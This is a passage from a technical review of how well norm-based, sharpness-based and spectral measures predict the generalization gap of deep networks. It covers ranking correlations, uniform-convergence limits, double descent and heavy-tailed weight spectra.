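Jiang and colleagues also tested bounds that divide the norm of the weights by the size of the perturbation the network can tolerate, which is a measure of sharpness. Removing the norm made no significant difference, so the useful part of these bounds was the sharpness.

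### Informative, with the wrong sign

The spectral bound had the strongest correlation with the gap of any norm in the table, but in the wrong direction. Depth accounts for much of this. With one final layer added, the networks had 7, 13 or 25 convolutional layers. If every layer had a spectral norm of 1.5, the product of the squared norms would be about 290, 38,000 and 640 million. By this measure the deepest networks would be by far the most complex, but they had the smallest gaps. For comparisons that differ only in depth, the spectral bound scored −0.908 and the number of weights −0.909, so the bound reflected little more than the number of layers.

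Jiang and colleagues used a test based on conditional mutual information to find out whether a measure is related to the gap in its own right. Mutual information here is how much knowing which of two networks has the larger measure reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap. Dividing by the total uncertainty gives a score from 0 to 1. The score ignores direction. The spectral bound's τ of −0.537 means that it orders about 77% of pairs wrongly, so predicting the opposite order would be right about 77% of the time. Knowing which network has the larger bound therefore removes about 22% of the uncertainty.

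The test repeats this calculation for pairs whose values of one or two hyperparameters are already known, and keeps the lowest score. If a measure and the gap are related only because both depend on depth, no information remains once the depths are known. The spectral bound scored between 0.20 and 0.28 when any single hyperparameter other than depth was known, but only 0.08 when depth was known. Its lowest score with two known hyperparameters was 0.036, which was still higher than the lowest score of any other norm, including the path norm's 0.024. The best sharpness measure reached 0.054, and the true gap with two points of noise scored 0.164.

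These scores are small and don't establish a cause. The test fixes at most two hyperparameters, so a measure that merely reflected three of them could still pass.

Depth is not the only problem, since the spectral bound's average correlation over the other six hyperparameters is −0.36. Rebalancing the layers turned the Frobenius product's negative correlation positive, but it would not help with these hyperparameters because it only affects comparisons between networks of different depths.

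If the spectral bound were reversed and used as a predictor, its τ would be higher than the path norm's. But no theorem supports the reversed version, and it would be reliable only if the sign of τ were the same in other experiments.

### The sign changes on ultrasound images

Vakanski and Xian (2021), in *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis*, tested 25 measures on networks that classify breast tumours in ultrasound images as benign or malignant. They trained 20 networks at each of seven depths, with networks ranging from about 68,000 to 152 million weights, and kept the other hyperparameters fixed.

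In their first experiment, with 3,574 images and training to 1% error, deeper networks again tended to have smaller gaps. This time the product of spectral norms had a τ of 0.41, the spectral bound 0.36, the path norm 0.23, and the product of Frobenius norms −0.20. A sharpness measure did best, at 0.49.

The sign may have changed because a product grows with depth only when the typical factor is above 1. If every layer had a spectral norm of 0.8, the product would be 0.21 for 7 layers and 0.004 for 25. These networks had no batch normalisation and trained with a very small learning rate, so spectral norms below 1 are plausible. The same layers would probably have Frobenius norms well above 1, which fits the opposite sign of the Frobenius product. If this is right, whether the spectral product rises or falls with depth depends on how the layers are scaled. This can't be the full explanation,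 because the spectral product also predicted the gap better than a sign-reversed count of the weights would have.

The second experiment used 562 images, dropout and batch normalisation, and stopped training when the error on a separate validation set no longer improved. Several correlations changed sign, with the Frobenius product's going from −0.20 to 0.32. But the gap was now misleading. The shallowest networks classified 65% of their training images and 62% of the test images correctly, against 89% and 75% for the deepest. The shallow networks had a smaller gap only because they hadn't learned much. When Vakanski and Xian ranked the networks by test error instead, the spectral product's τ went from 0.28 to −0.52. This is a good argument for Jiang and colleagues' rule of comparing networks only at equal training loss.

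### The worst case

An average can hide consistent failures. Suppose a measure always orders the networks correctly in nine of ten kinds of comparison and always wrongly in the other. Its average accuracy is 90%, or a Ψ of 0.8, but a theory behind it would predict the wrong direction for the tenth effect.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues therefore judged each measure by its worst result (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers while varying depth, width, learning rate and the number of training examples. They trained ten networks per setting, each with a different random seed. For every two settings that differed in a single hyperparameter, they compared all 100 pairs of networks with one from each setting. The "sign-error" is the weighted share of these pairs that a measure orders wrongly. Pairs with close generalization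 gaps count less, and pairs whose difference could be noise are excluded. A measure's final score is its highest sign-error over all such comparisons.

In 1.6 million evaluations, all 24 measures, including those based on sharpness, had a worst-case sign-error of 100%. This means that for each measure, there was at least one hyperparameter change whose effect it predicted wrongly for every pair of networks.

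This criterion is severe. With many comparisons, one bad case is enough for the worst possible score, so the result can't separate a measure that fails once from one that fails half the time. The breakdown by hyperparameter is more useful:

- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons had differences larger than the noise. The networks were all so large that extra width hardly affected the gap, so a low score for width in an unfiltered study may mean very little.
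- **Depth.** On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than a coin flip on average, whereas the path norm had scored 0.934 in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the other families. In the earlier study the spectral bound and the distance from initialisation had been strongly negative here.

Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the two studies cover different populations of networks. Most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, and none of Dziugaite and colleagues' did. In both studies, the path norm and some sharpness measures did well on average, and products of spectral norms did poorly.

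### The 2020 competition

Both studies tested measures that their authors had picked from the literature. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, describe a NeurIPS competition in which anyone could propose a measure. Entrants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with larger gaps. The organisers ran the programs on hidden collections of networks that had been trained close to 100% accuracy or to a fixed loss. Four collections, covering flowers, pets, clothing and CIFAR-10, decided the result.

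The winning entry measured the quality of the network's internal representations of the images rather than the norm of its weights (Natekar and Sharma, 2020, *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*). *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (2021) classifies the top two entries as perturbation and sharpness measures.

The only score that counted was conditional mutual information, which ignores whether a relationship is positive or negative. A measure that ranked every collection backwards could in principle have won, so norms with the wrong sign were at no disadvantage. The result is still better evidence of what worked than of how badly any particular norm did.

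### Repetitions in 2026

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with newer architectures, including residual networks and a vision transformer. They adjusted the path norm and the product of spectral norms for depth by taking a root that depends on the number of layers. When they pooled networks from four architectures, the parameter norm ordered 39% of pairs wrongly, the spectral product 43% and the path norm 47%, corresponding to τ values of about 0.21, 0.14 and 0.06. The depth adjustment may have helped avoid the strongly negative correlations reported in 2019, but the adjusted norms were still poor predictors.

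Most of their analysis combines a norm with a sharpness measure. They consider only pairs in which one network is lower on both, and count how often that network has the larger gap. Keeping the sharpness measure fixed shows how much the choice of norm matters:

| Norm, combined with the same curvature-based sharpness | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
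| Parameter norm | 2.4% wrong | 49.5% wrong |
| Path norm | 12.8% wrong | 61.0% wrong |
| Spectral product | 47.4% wrong | 80.6% wrong |

The parameter norm did best in both columns, even though rescaling layers can change it arbitrarily. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps the layers balanced during training. However, the result did not hold for the second architecture. For ResNet18, measuring sharpness with larger perturbations reduced the errors to about 5% or less with all three norms, which again suggests that sharpness accounted for most of the accuracy.

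Their most reliable complexity measure is the "function norm", the size of the network's scores on a fixed set of images after subtracting each image's average score. It doesn't use the weights directly, and it ordered only 12% of the pooled pairs wrongly. This may be partly because they define the gap as test loss minus training loss. Larger scores increase the loss on confident mistakes, so they can raise the test loss even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

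In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) applied Ψ and the sign-error to three convolutional architectures, tested on clean and artificially degraded CIFAR-10 images. Norms and margins gave mixed results, while sharpness measures were more consistent. For one architecture on degraded images, many measures were close to chance when the learning rate varied but more reliable when weight decay varied.

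They also used each measure to pick one network from a set of candidates, and scored the choice from 0 (the smallest gap on degraded images) to 1 (the largest). Random choice averaged 0.39. The best measure, sharpness multiplied by the distance from the initial weights, scored 0.13. Choosing the network with the highest accuracy on held-out clean images scored 0.18. When there is data to hold out, the best measure is therefore only a modest improvement on ordinary validation, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

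### Can a bound be right if it ranks networks wrongly?

None of the results above refutes a theorem, because a valid upper limit can rank networks in reverse order. Defenders of norm-based bounds can therefore reply that these experiments test a claim that is not part of the theorems.

The reply works only for loose bounds, though. Suppose a bound never exceeds the true gap by more than 3 points, and two networks have gaps of 12 and 7. The bound is at least 12 for the first and at most 10 for the second, so it ranks them correctly. In general, a valid bound can misorder two networks only if it exceeds the smaller gap by at least the difference between the gaps. A bound that often misorders networks with very different gaps is therefore too loose to explain why one does better than the other.

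Dziugaite and colleagues discuss two related defences of generalization bounds. One is that the constants in most bounds are not the best possible, and the other is that bounds are meant to identify qualitative patterns or inspire new algorithms. Poor constants don't matter in a ranking test, because multiplying a measure by a constant leaves the order unchanged. If the purpose is to identify patterns, one should test whether the bound moves in the same direction as the generalization gap.

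A better defence of norms is that a norm may be informative under one training procedure and not under others. One example is the support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the shortest weight vector giving every training example a margin of at least 1. A bound based on its length can explain why the classifier generalises even when the data have far more dimensions than examples. Rescaling the vector after training would change the bound without changing any prediction, so the length is informative only because the training rule determines it from the data.

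Changing a deep network's dropout rate or learning rate changes how it is trained, so the same norm can mean different things in two networks trained with different settings. Norms may rank networks more accurately when the training procedure stays fixed and only the data change.

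## How the measures respond to more data, wrong labels, longer training and larger models

When networks are trained in the same way, wrong labels raise the test error and extra training examples lower it. Continuing to train a network after it has fitted its data usually changes the test error little, and widening the network often lowers it. A good complexity measure should move in the same direction as the test error in all four cases. In a well-known experiment, norms were higher for random labels, as they should be, but in later studies their response to all four changes depended on details such as the batch size, the learning rate and the layer.

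### Wrong labels

In 2017 Neyshabur and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier on subsets of CIFAR-10, with either true or random labels. Every network reached zero training error. They divided four measures by the squared margin: the product of squared Frobenius norms, the product of squared spectral norms, the ℓ₁ path norm and the ℓ₂ path norm. All four were higher for random labels, and the difference grew with the number of examples. The growing difference makes sense because the network has to memorise each extra random label separately, while an extra true label often fits a pattern it has already learned.

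In another experiment, every network had to fit the same 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Test error and the norms both rose with the number of random labels. This is weaker evidence because the networks with more random labels also had more images to fit, which alone can raise a norm.

How a measure responds to wrong labels can also depend on the learning rate. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on 10,000 pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) grouped into two classes, and corrupted a growing share of the labels. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. At a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10⁴ and 10⁵ and fell as more labels became wrong, whereas at 0.1 it was close to zero and rose. The trend also reversed under Adam, an optimiser that adapts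 the step size for each weight, when the learning rate changed from 0.01 to 0.001.

A PAC-Bayes measure that compares the size of the weights with the noise they tolerate was less sensitive to such settings. But for a given number of training examples, it had nearly the same value on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors were very different.

### More data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained fully connected networks on growing subsets of the MNIST digits. The main networks had a depth of five and a width of 1,024, and each training step used one example. They stopped training each network once 99% of its training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that the networks would be comparable.

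As the number of training examples m increased, the test error fell as m^(−0.43), the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to m. Ten times as many examples therefore cut the error by 63%, but multiplied the distance by at least 2.5 and the product by 10. The numerators of the spectral-complexity and PAC-Bayes bounds grew about fifteenfold, while their denominators, which are proportional to √m, grew by a factor of 3.2, so the bounds rose by a factor of almost five.

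The result depends on the setting:

| Setting | Bounds, with ten times the data | Test error, with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | × 4.8 | × 0.37 |
| Main experiment, using the median margin | × 3.0 | × 0.37 |
| 32 examples per step | × 0.59 | × 0.36 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | × 0.86 | × 0.45 |

With larger batches, the bounds no longer rose with the number of examples, but they still fell more slowly than the error. With the number of examples fixed at 16,384, switching to large batches lowered the bounds by a factor of about 100, while the test error rose slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that noise in the training steps pushes the weights further from their starting point without harming the predictions.

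Two networks that started from the same weights but trained on different samples also ended further apart as the samples grew, as did two networks trained on the same examples in a different order. Training therefore did not always end near one point that could replace the initial weights as the reference matrix and keep the distance small. Cross-entropy, which rewards ever larger scores, was not the only cause of the growth. With a squared-error loss, whose minimum lies at a finite distance, the distance from the initial weights still grew as m^0.35.

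Bounds based on the number of weights are far too large, but they don't have this problem. The number of weights stays the same as data are added, so the bounds fall as 1/√m.

### Limits of uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to uniform convergence, which nearly all these bounds rely on. A uniform-convergence bound limits how much training error and error on new data can differ for any function in a given class.

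A smaller class of functions gives a tighter bound. The smallest useful class contains only the functions that the training method produces from typical training sets. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that even this class can give a nearly vacuous bound.

The simplest example is a linear classifier. A few of the input values carry a signal that separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The other D values are random noise with a squared length of about 32. The weights start at zero, and training adds each input to them, multiplied by its label. The final weights therefore contain both the signal and a trace of every training example's noise.

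An example's margin is the classifier's score multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the classifier is correct. The signal contributes 4 to the margin of every example. For a new example, the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D). This is about 1 if D is a thousand times m, so the classifier gets fewer than one new example in 10,000 wrong. The weights already contain the noise from each training example, so for those examples the noise adds about 32, for a total margin of about 36.

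Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the noise's contribution from 32 to −32 and the total to −28, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. The reversed training set was exactly as likely to occur as the original, because the noise is symmetric.

A uniform-convergence bound must hold for this classifier on the reversed set. The classifier's error is almost zero on new data and 100% on the reversed set, so the bound must be close to 100%. The theorem allows a small share of unusual training sets to be excluded, but they must be the same sets for every classifier, and each classifier has its own reversed set.

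The norm-based bound for linear scores also fails on this example. The weight vector has length about 6√m and the inputs have length about 5.7. With a training score of 36, the error term is 6√m × 5.7/(36√m), or roughly 0.94 for any m, because the growth in the norm cancels the benefit of more data.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes were points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of training points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of the moved points, even when there were about 60,000. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has small irregularities around the training points, where new examples rarely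 fall.

The theorem concerns constructed examples, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes weight decay. Their argument also does not settle whether a norm can rank networks trained on equal amounts of data. But it gives reason to doubt that a better norm alone would make these bounds tight, since no choice of norm can give a smaller class than the one they used.

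### Spectral complexity and learning curves

A norm that grows with the amount of data can still help predict test error. D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit Bias Produces Neural Scaling Laws in Learning Curves*, used the growth of spectral complexity to predict how quickly test error falls as data are added. They trained a simple convolutional network (CNN), a residual network (ResNet) and a vision transformer (ViT) on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without weight decay, and tracked test error and spectral complexity R throughout training.

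Early in training, the test error fell along a curve that was the same for every size of training set:

error ≈ k₁R^(−γ₁) + q₁.

Networks with more data followed this curve further before their error levelled off or rose. The value of R at which the test error was lowest grew with the number of examples m:

R_best ≈ k₂m^(γ₂) + q₂.

When the constants q₁ and q₂ are negligible, the two formulas together imply that the lowest error falls as m^(−γ₁γ₂). For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, γ₁ was 0.53 and γ₂ was 1.01, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.54. A direct fit to the test errors gave 0.56. Across all nine combinations of architecture and dataset, the predicted and measured exponents differed by at most 0.12.

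D'Amico and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with other norms:

| Exponent on CIFAR-10 | CNN | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from spectral complexity | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Measured in the main experiment | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Predicted from the Frobenius norm | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Predicted from the product of spectral norms | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Measured in the repeat | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

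They conclude that only spectral complexity captures the scaling properly. This is a little too strong, because the prediction from the product of spectral norms was within the margin of error for the transformer. The measured exponent for the CNN also changed from 0.25 to 0.18 between experiments, a difference about as large as some of the prediction errors. Most predictions stayed close to the measured exponents when weight decay was added, but for one ResNet the predicted exponent was 0.27 and the measured exponent was 0.53.

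Early in training, higher spectral complexity went with lower test error, so this success doesn't support the usual reading of spectral complexity as a measure of overfitting. R seems to reflect how much of the pattern a network has learned, and more data lets the network learn more before overfitting begins.

D'Amico and colleagues derived a similar law for a perceptron, a classifier with a single layer of weights. With α examples per weight and weights of norm λ, the error is proportional to 1/√(αλ) when λ is much larger than 1 and much smaller than α. In that range, doubling either the data or the norm cuts the error by 29%.

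The size of R is also hard to interpret. Squaring R would halve γ₁ and double γ₂, so the predicted exponent would stay the same. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, γ₁ was 0.0124 and γ₂ was 18.4. Taken literally, these values mean that doubling the data multiplies the growing part of R_best by about 350,000, and that doubling R lowers the error by less than 1%. The prediction is accurate, but R is hardly a plausible estimate of the number of examples the network needs. The experiments also cover only image classifiers, each at a single size.

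### Longer training and small changes in settings

When D'Amico and colleagues switched the CNN's optimiser from Adam to stochastic gradient descent, γ₁ rose and γ₂ fell, but the predicted exponent stayed about the same. When a norm is used alone, no second quantity offsets a change in it. Zhang and Louis call a measure fragile if it changes greatly when a small change in training barely affects the test error, and they tested many measures for fragility.

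They trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST images. With momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 10⁻¹ and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was similar in all three cases. Their formula divides the path norm by √m, where m is the number of training images, but this accounts for only a factor of 22 in the decrease over this range.

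The effect of more data on Frobenius and spectral norms also depended on the optimizer or learning rate. For DenseNet-121, a 121-layer classifier, the Frobenius distance from the initial weights fell and then rose under Adam as the data increased, but fell almost steadily with momentum. The spectral distance fell and then rose sharply under Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, but moved in only one direction at 0.01. The accuracy curves remained close in each comparison.

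After ResNet-50 reached 100% training accuracy at a learning rate of 0.01, further training with Adam kept increasing the size of the weights and their Frobenius distance from initialisation, while both stayed nearly constant with momentum. The spectral distance from initialisation rose slowly with Adam and fell slightly with momentum. The margin stabilised with both optimisers.

Zhang and Louis also computed a fragility score. They trained three architectures on two datasets with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. Within each combination of architecture and dataset, they took all pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. The table shows the factor by which each measure typically differed between the two networks in a pair.

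| Measure | Typical factor |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| Ratio of Frobenius to spectral norms | 1.14 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Parameter norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Spectral distance from initial weights | 3.9 |
| Frobenius distance from initial weights | 4.1 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 10²⁰ |
| Product of spectral norms | 10²⁸ |

The products did so badly largely because the networks were deep. A factor of 3 per layer becomes about 7 × 10²³ over 50 layers. For the shallowest architecture on CIFAR-10, the typical factor for the product of spectral norms was only 38. The ratio of Frobenius to spectral norms, which is closely related to the stable rank, was much steadier, probably because the overall scale of each matrix cancels. The number of weights is perfectly steady but cannot distinguish networks of the same architecture, so steadiness alone does not make a measure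 good.

Part of the instability may come from batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 normally use. Zhang and Louis proved that training a normalised network with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same function at every step as training it with an exponentially increasing learning rate and a matching schedule of weight decay, although the weights differ in size. Weights that grow by an extra 0.05% per step are about 22,000 times larger after 20,000 steps. In their experiment on a small normalised network, the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error hardly moved. Absorbing the normalisation into the weights before measuring them would remove this effect.

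Scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because different optimisers can also reach different solutions. In linear regression with more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Suppose training finds the one with the smallest ℓ_p norm, for some p above 1 and up to 2, and we then measure its ℓ_r norm. Zhang and Louis showed in earlier work that the ℓ_r norm keeps changing in one direction as data are added if r is less than 2(p − 1), and levels off if r is greater. The ℓ₁.₅ norm therefore keeps changing if training minimises the ℓ₂ norm, but levels off if training minimises the ℓ₁.₅ norm. They suggest that changing the optimiser may have a similar effect in deep networks.

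One objection is that a measure *should* depend on the optimiser, because optimisers affect generalisation. Zhang and Louis accept this when the predictions change, but they criticise measures that change by orders of magnitude when the test error does not. Their criticism is fair, but it applies less to experiments that train every network with the same settings, as D'Amico and colleagues' do.

### Measuring the function instead of the weights

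Zhang and Louis compare these measures with a PAC-Bayes bound that Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed in 2020, which doesn't use the trained weights. It starts from the probability P that a network with random weights classifies every training example correctly. For two classes and m examples, the error ε of a function drawn at random from those that fit the data satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/δ′)) / (m − 1).

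Here δ and δ′ are the permitted probabilities of an unlucky training set and an unlucky draw of the function. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, and δ and δ′ are both 0.01. If P is e^(−1,000), the error is below 9.7%. If every possible labelling were equally likely, P would be 2^(−10,000) and the bound would be 50%, the error rate of guessing. The bound is therefore low when the architecture makes functions that fit the data much more likely than that, even if P is tiny.

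Researchers estimate P with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes infinitely wide networks. The resulting bound rose with the share of wrong labels and put MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order of difficulty. Zhang and Louis also rearranged the pixels of MNIST images. With the same rearrangement for all images, a fully connected network had a test error of about 3% and the bound was 14%. With separate random rearrangements for training and test images, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53%. In the second case, the path norm ranged from 0.1 to 6.6, depending on the optimiser and stopping rule.

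The bound is steady partly because it depends only on the architecture and training data, so it cannot explain why one optimiser generalises better than another. The Gaussian process also does not model feature learning, the way finite networks adapt their internal representations to the data. The bound is a useful standard for judging how measures respond to data, but it can't replace a measure of a single trained network.

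### Larger models

In Neyshabur and colleagues' 2017 experiments on MNIST, two-layer networks needed only 32 hidden units to reach zero training error, but larger networks had lower test error. The norm-based measures fell as the networks grew to 128 units. Beyond that, the Frobenius product and the ℓ₁ path norm rose, and the spectral measure rose somewhat beyond 512 units. The ℓ₂ path norm followed the test error more closely, but the bound based on it also includes the number of hidden units, which removes this advantage.

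Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained two-layer networks with 64 to 32,768 hidden units on CIFAR-10 and measured each layer separately. In the first layer, the Frobenius and spectral norms eventually rose with width, but the distance from the initial weights fell. Most of the norm in a wide layer comes from its random initial weights, and training changes each unit only slightly. In the second layer, both the Frobenius norm and the distance from the initial weights fell with width.

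They used this to derive a bound that adds up the contributions of individual hidden units. Each contribution depends on how far the unit's incoming weights have moved from their initial values, multiplied by the length of its outgoing weights. In the experiments, both factors shrank faster than 1/√h, where h is the number of hidden units, so their product shrank faster than 1/h and the sum over all h units fell as the network grew. The bound also depends on the initial weights and the size of the second layer. As width increased, the whole bound fell along with the test error, whereas the earlier bounds rose. But it covers only two-layer networks, and it relies on the distance from the initial weights, which grew with more data in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments.

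Increasing the number of parameters can also produce double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. The peak is puzzling if the number of parameters measures capacity, because the largest models should then overfit most.

One possible explanation is that a model that can barely fit the data may need weights with a very large norm, and extra parameters allow a smaller norm. Suppose a linear model with two weights has to output 0 for the input (1, 0) and 1 for the input (1, 0.1). The only exact solution is (0, 10), which has a norm of 10. If the inputs have a third value that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, the exact solution with the smallest norm is about (0, 0.1, 0.99), which has a norm of about 1.

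Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, worked out the relation between test error and norm for linear regression and random-feature models. A random-feature model resembles a two-layer network whose first layer stays random while only the output weights are trained. When they plotted test error against the ℓ₂ norm of the trained weights instead of the number of parameters, double descent disappeared. The error followed the classical U-shaped curve when there were fewer parameters than examples, and rose with the norm when there were more, almost linearly if there was little regularisation. Adding parameters beyond the peak in test error reduces both the norm and the error.

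The norm alone doesn't determine the error. In Wang and colleagues' random-feature simulations with 100 examples, a model with fewer parameters than examples could have the same norm as a model with more. The larger model then had the lower error. Predicting the error from the norm therefore also requires knowing whether the model has more or fewer parameters than examples. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the ℓ₂ norm is the best measure of capacity.

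Their result fits the second layer of Neyshabur, Li and colleagues' networks, where the norm and the test error both fell as the width increased. It does not apply to the first layer, which random-feature models leave untrained. In that layer, the norm eventually rose with width even though the test error kept falling.

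## Measures based on the shape of the whole spectrum

A norm reflects both the overall size of a matrix's singular values and their distribution. The optimiser and the length of training strongly affect the size, so some researchers judge networks mainly by the distribution. Their best-known measure is the tail exponent α, which describes how quickly large squared singular values become rarer as their size increases. In 2021 a measure built from α ranked published image classifiers by accuracy almost perfectly, but plain norms did nearly as well. Two papers from late 2026 disagree about whether such measures indicate anything about a network's quality.

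### The random spectrum and the heavy tail

Write s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … for the squared singular values of a layer. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives their distribution in a large random matrix. If the matrix has N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1/N, the density at s is

√((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)) / (2πγs), with s₊ = (1 + √γ)², s₋ = (1 − √γ)² and γ = M/N.

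Almost no values lie outside the two edges. For a square matrix the edges are 0 and 4, which correspond to singular values of 0 and 2. For a 4,096×1,024 matrix, γ is 1/4 and the edges are 0.25 and 2.25.

Training pushes some values beyond the upper edge. In many trained networks, the upper part of the spectrum looks roughly like a power law, with a density proportional to s^(−α) above some cut-off. Each time s doubles in this range, the number of values above s falls by a factor of 2^(α−1). That factor is 2 for α = 2, 8 for α = 4 and 32 for α = 6, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

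Martin and Mahoney built their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation on this observation. According to the theory, training creates correlations among the weights at many scales, and these produce the heavy tail, so a smaller α indicates a better model, down to about 2. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) summarises the theory's six stages. A layer starts out random, then deviates slightly from randomness. A few outliers then appear above a random bulk, the bulk spreads out, and a heavy tail forms. If regularisation is too strong, the rank finally collapses. Smaller training batches tend to move a layer further through these stages.

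The recommended range for α varies. Preen and Smith consider 2 to 4 healthy, with lower values indicating overfitting and higher values indicating too little training. Mason-Williams and colleagues put the upper limit at 6.

### Fitting the exponent

One common method, the Hill estimator, uses the k largest values and the next one below them as the cut-off:

α = 1 + k / [ln(s₁/sₖ₊₁) + ln(s₂/sₖ₊₁) + … + ln(sₖ/sₖ₊₁)].

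Suppose the four largest values are 4, 3, 2 and 1. With k = 3, the logarithms add up to ln 24 ≈ 3.18, and α is 1.94. With k = 2, they add up to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and α is 2.82. Moving the cut-off by one value changes α by almost 0.9. Real layers have far more values, which makes the estimate steadier. Mason-Williams and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a reliable fit needs at least 50 values in the tail.

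WeightWatcher, the software that Martin and Mahoney use, picks the cut-off automatically. It fits α to the values above each of many candidates and keeps the candidate for which the fitted and actual cumulative distributions are closest. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) leaves any layer with an α of 8 or more out of the network's average, on the grounds that a power law fits the layer badly or that the layer is close to random. This also removes the layers that are the least trained according to the theory.

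Mason-Williams and colleagues used WeightWatcher to compute α for 10,000 untrained 512×512 layers. The median was 9.0, but values ranged from 3.5 to 57, and about 17% fell between 2 and 6, so an untrained layer can look well trained by chance. The choice of estimator matters even more. Applying the Hill formula to the upper half of the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum of a square matrix gives an α of about 2.1, which would count as excellent. A "healthy" range for α therefore means little unless the fitting method is specified.

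The tail may also not follow a power law. Mason-Williams and colleagues pooled the values from 100 small networks and compared a power law with a log-normal curve, a stretched exponential and a power law with an exponential cut-off. All three alternatives fitted every layer significantly better than the power law. For larger models, most comparisons were inconclusive, including the comparison with the log-normal curve for all 145 layers of GPT-2 Large. These results weaken the analogy with physical systems, where a power law indicates correlations at all scales, but α can still be a useful summary of how steeply the spectrum falls.

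### From layers to a whole network

Researchers combine the layers' values in several ways:

- The average α is the mean of the layers' exponents.
- The weighted α is the mean of α · log₁₀ s₁, so layers with a large spectral norm count for more.
- The log α-norm is the mean of log₁₀(s₁^α + s₂^α + …), using each layer's own α.
- The log Frobenius and log spectral norms are the means of the logarithms of the squared norms.

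Martin and Mahoney introduced the weighted α in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019). It is usually close to the log α-norm because the largest value dominates the sum. If a layer's values are 100, 10 and 1 and α is 2, the sum of their squares is 10,101 and its logarithm is 4.004, while α · log₁₀ s₁ is 4. The same paper shows that, for matrices of finite size, α · log s₁ is approximately the logarithm of the squared Frobenius norm. The weighted α is therefore closely related to the norms it is meant to improve on.

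Unlike α and the average log norms, the weighted α changes under layer rescaling, because it gives layers different weights. Suppose two layers have exponents of 2 and 4, and s₁ is 10 in both. The weighted α is (2 + 4)/2 = 3. Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the function the same, but changes s₁ to 1,000 and 0.1 and lowers the weighted α to (6 − 4)/2 = 1.

### Pre-trained models in 2021

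In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) applied these measures to hundreds of published models without using any training or test data. They looked most closely at several series of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, where each series contains networks of different sizes with the same basic design. The table shows Kendall's τ between each measure and the reported test accuracy. A τ of −1 means that lower values of the measure always went with higher accuracy.

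| Series | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted α | Log α-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | −0.79 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| ResNet (5 models) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| ResNet-1K (19 models) | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.89 | −0.88 |
| DenseNet (4 models) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These correlations are much stronger than those of the norms in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, and they have the sign that theory predicts. But the plain norms did almost as well as the measures that use α. On VGG and DenseNet, a linear fit on the log spectral norm predicted accuracy more precisely than one on the weighted α. The weighted α had a clear advantage only on the residual networks.

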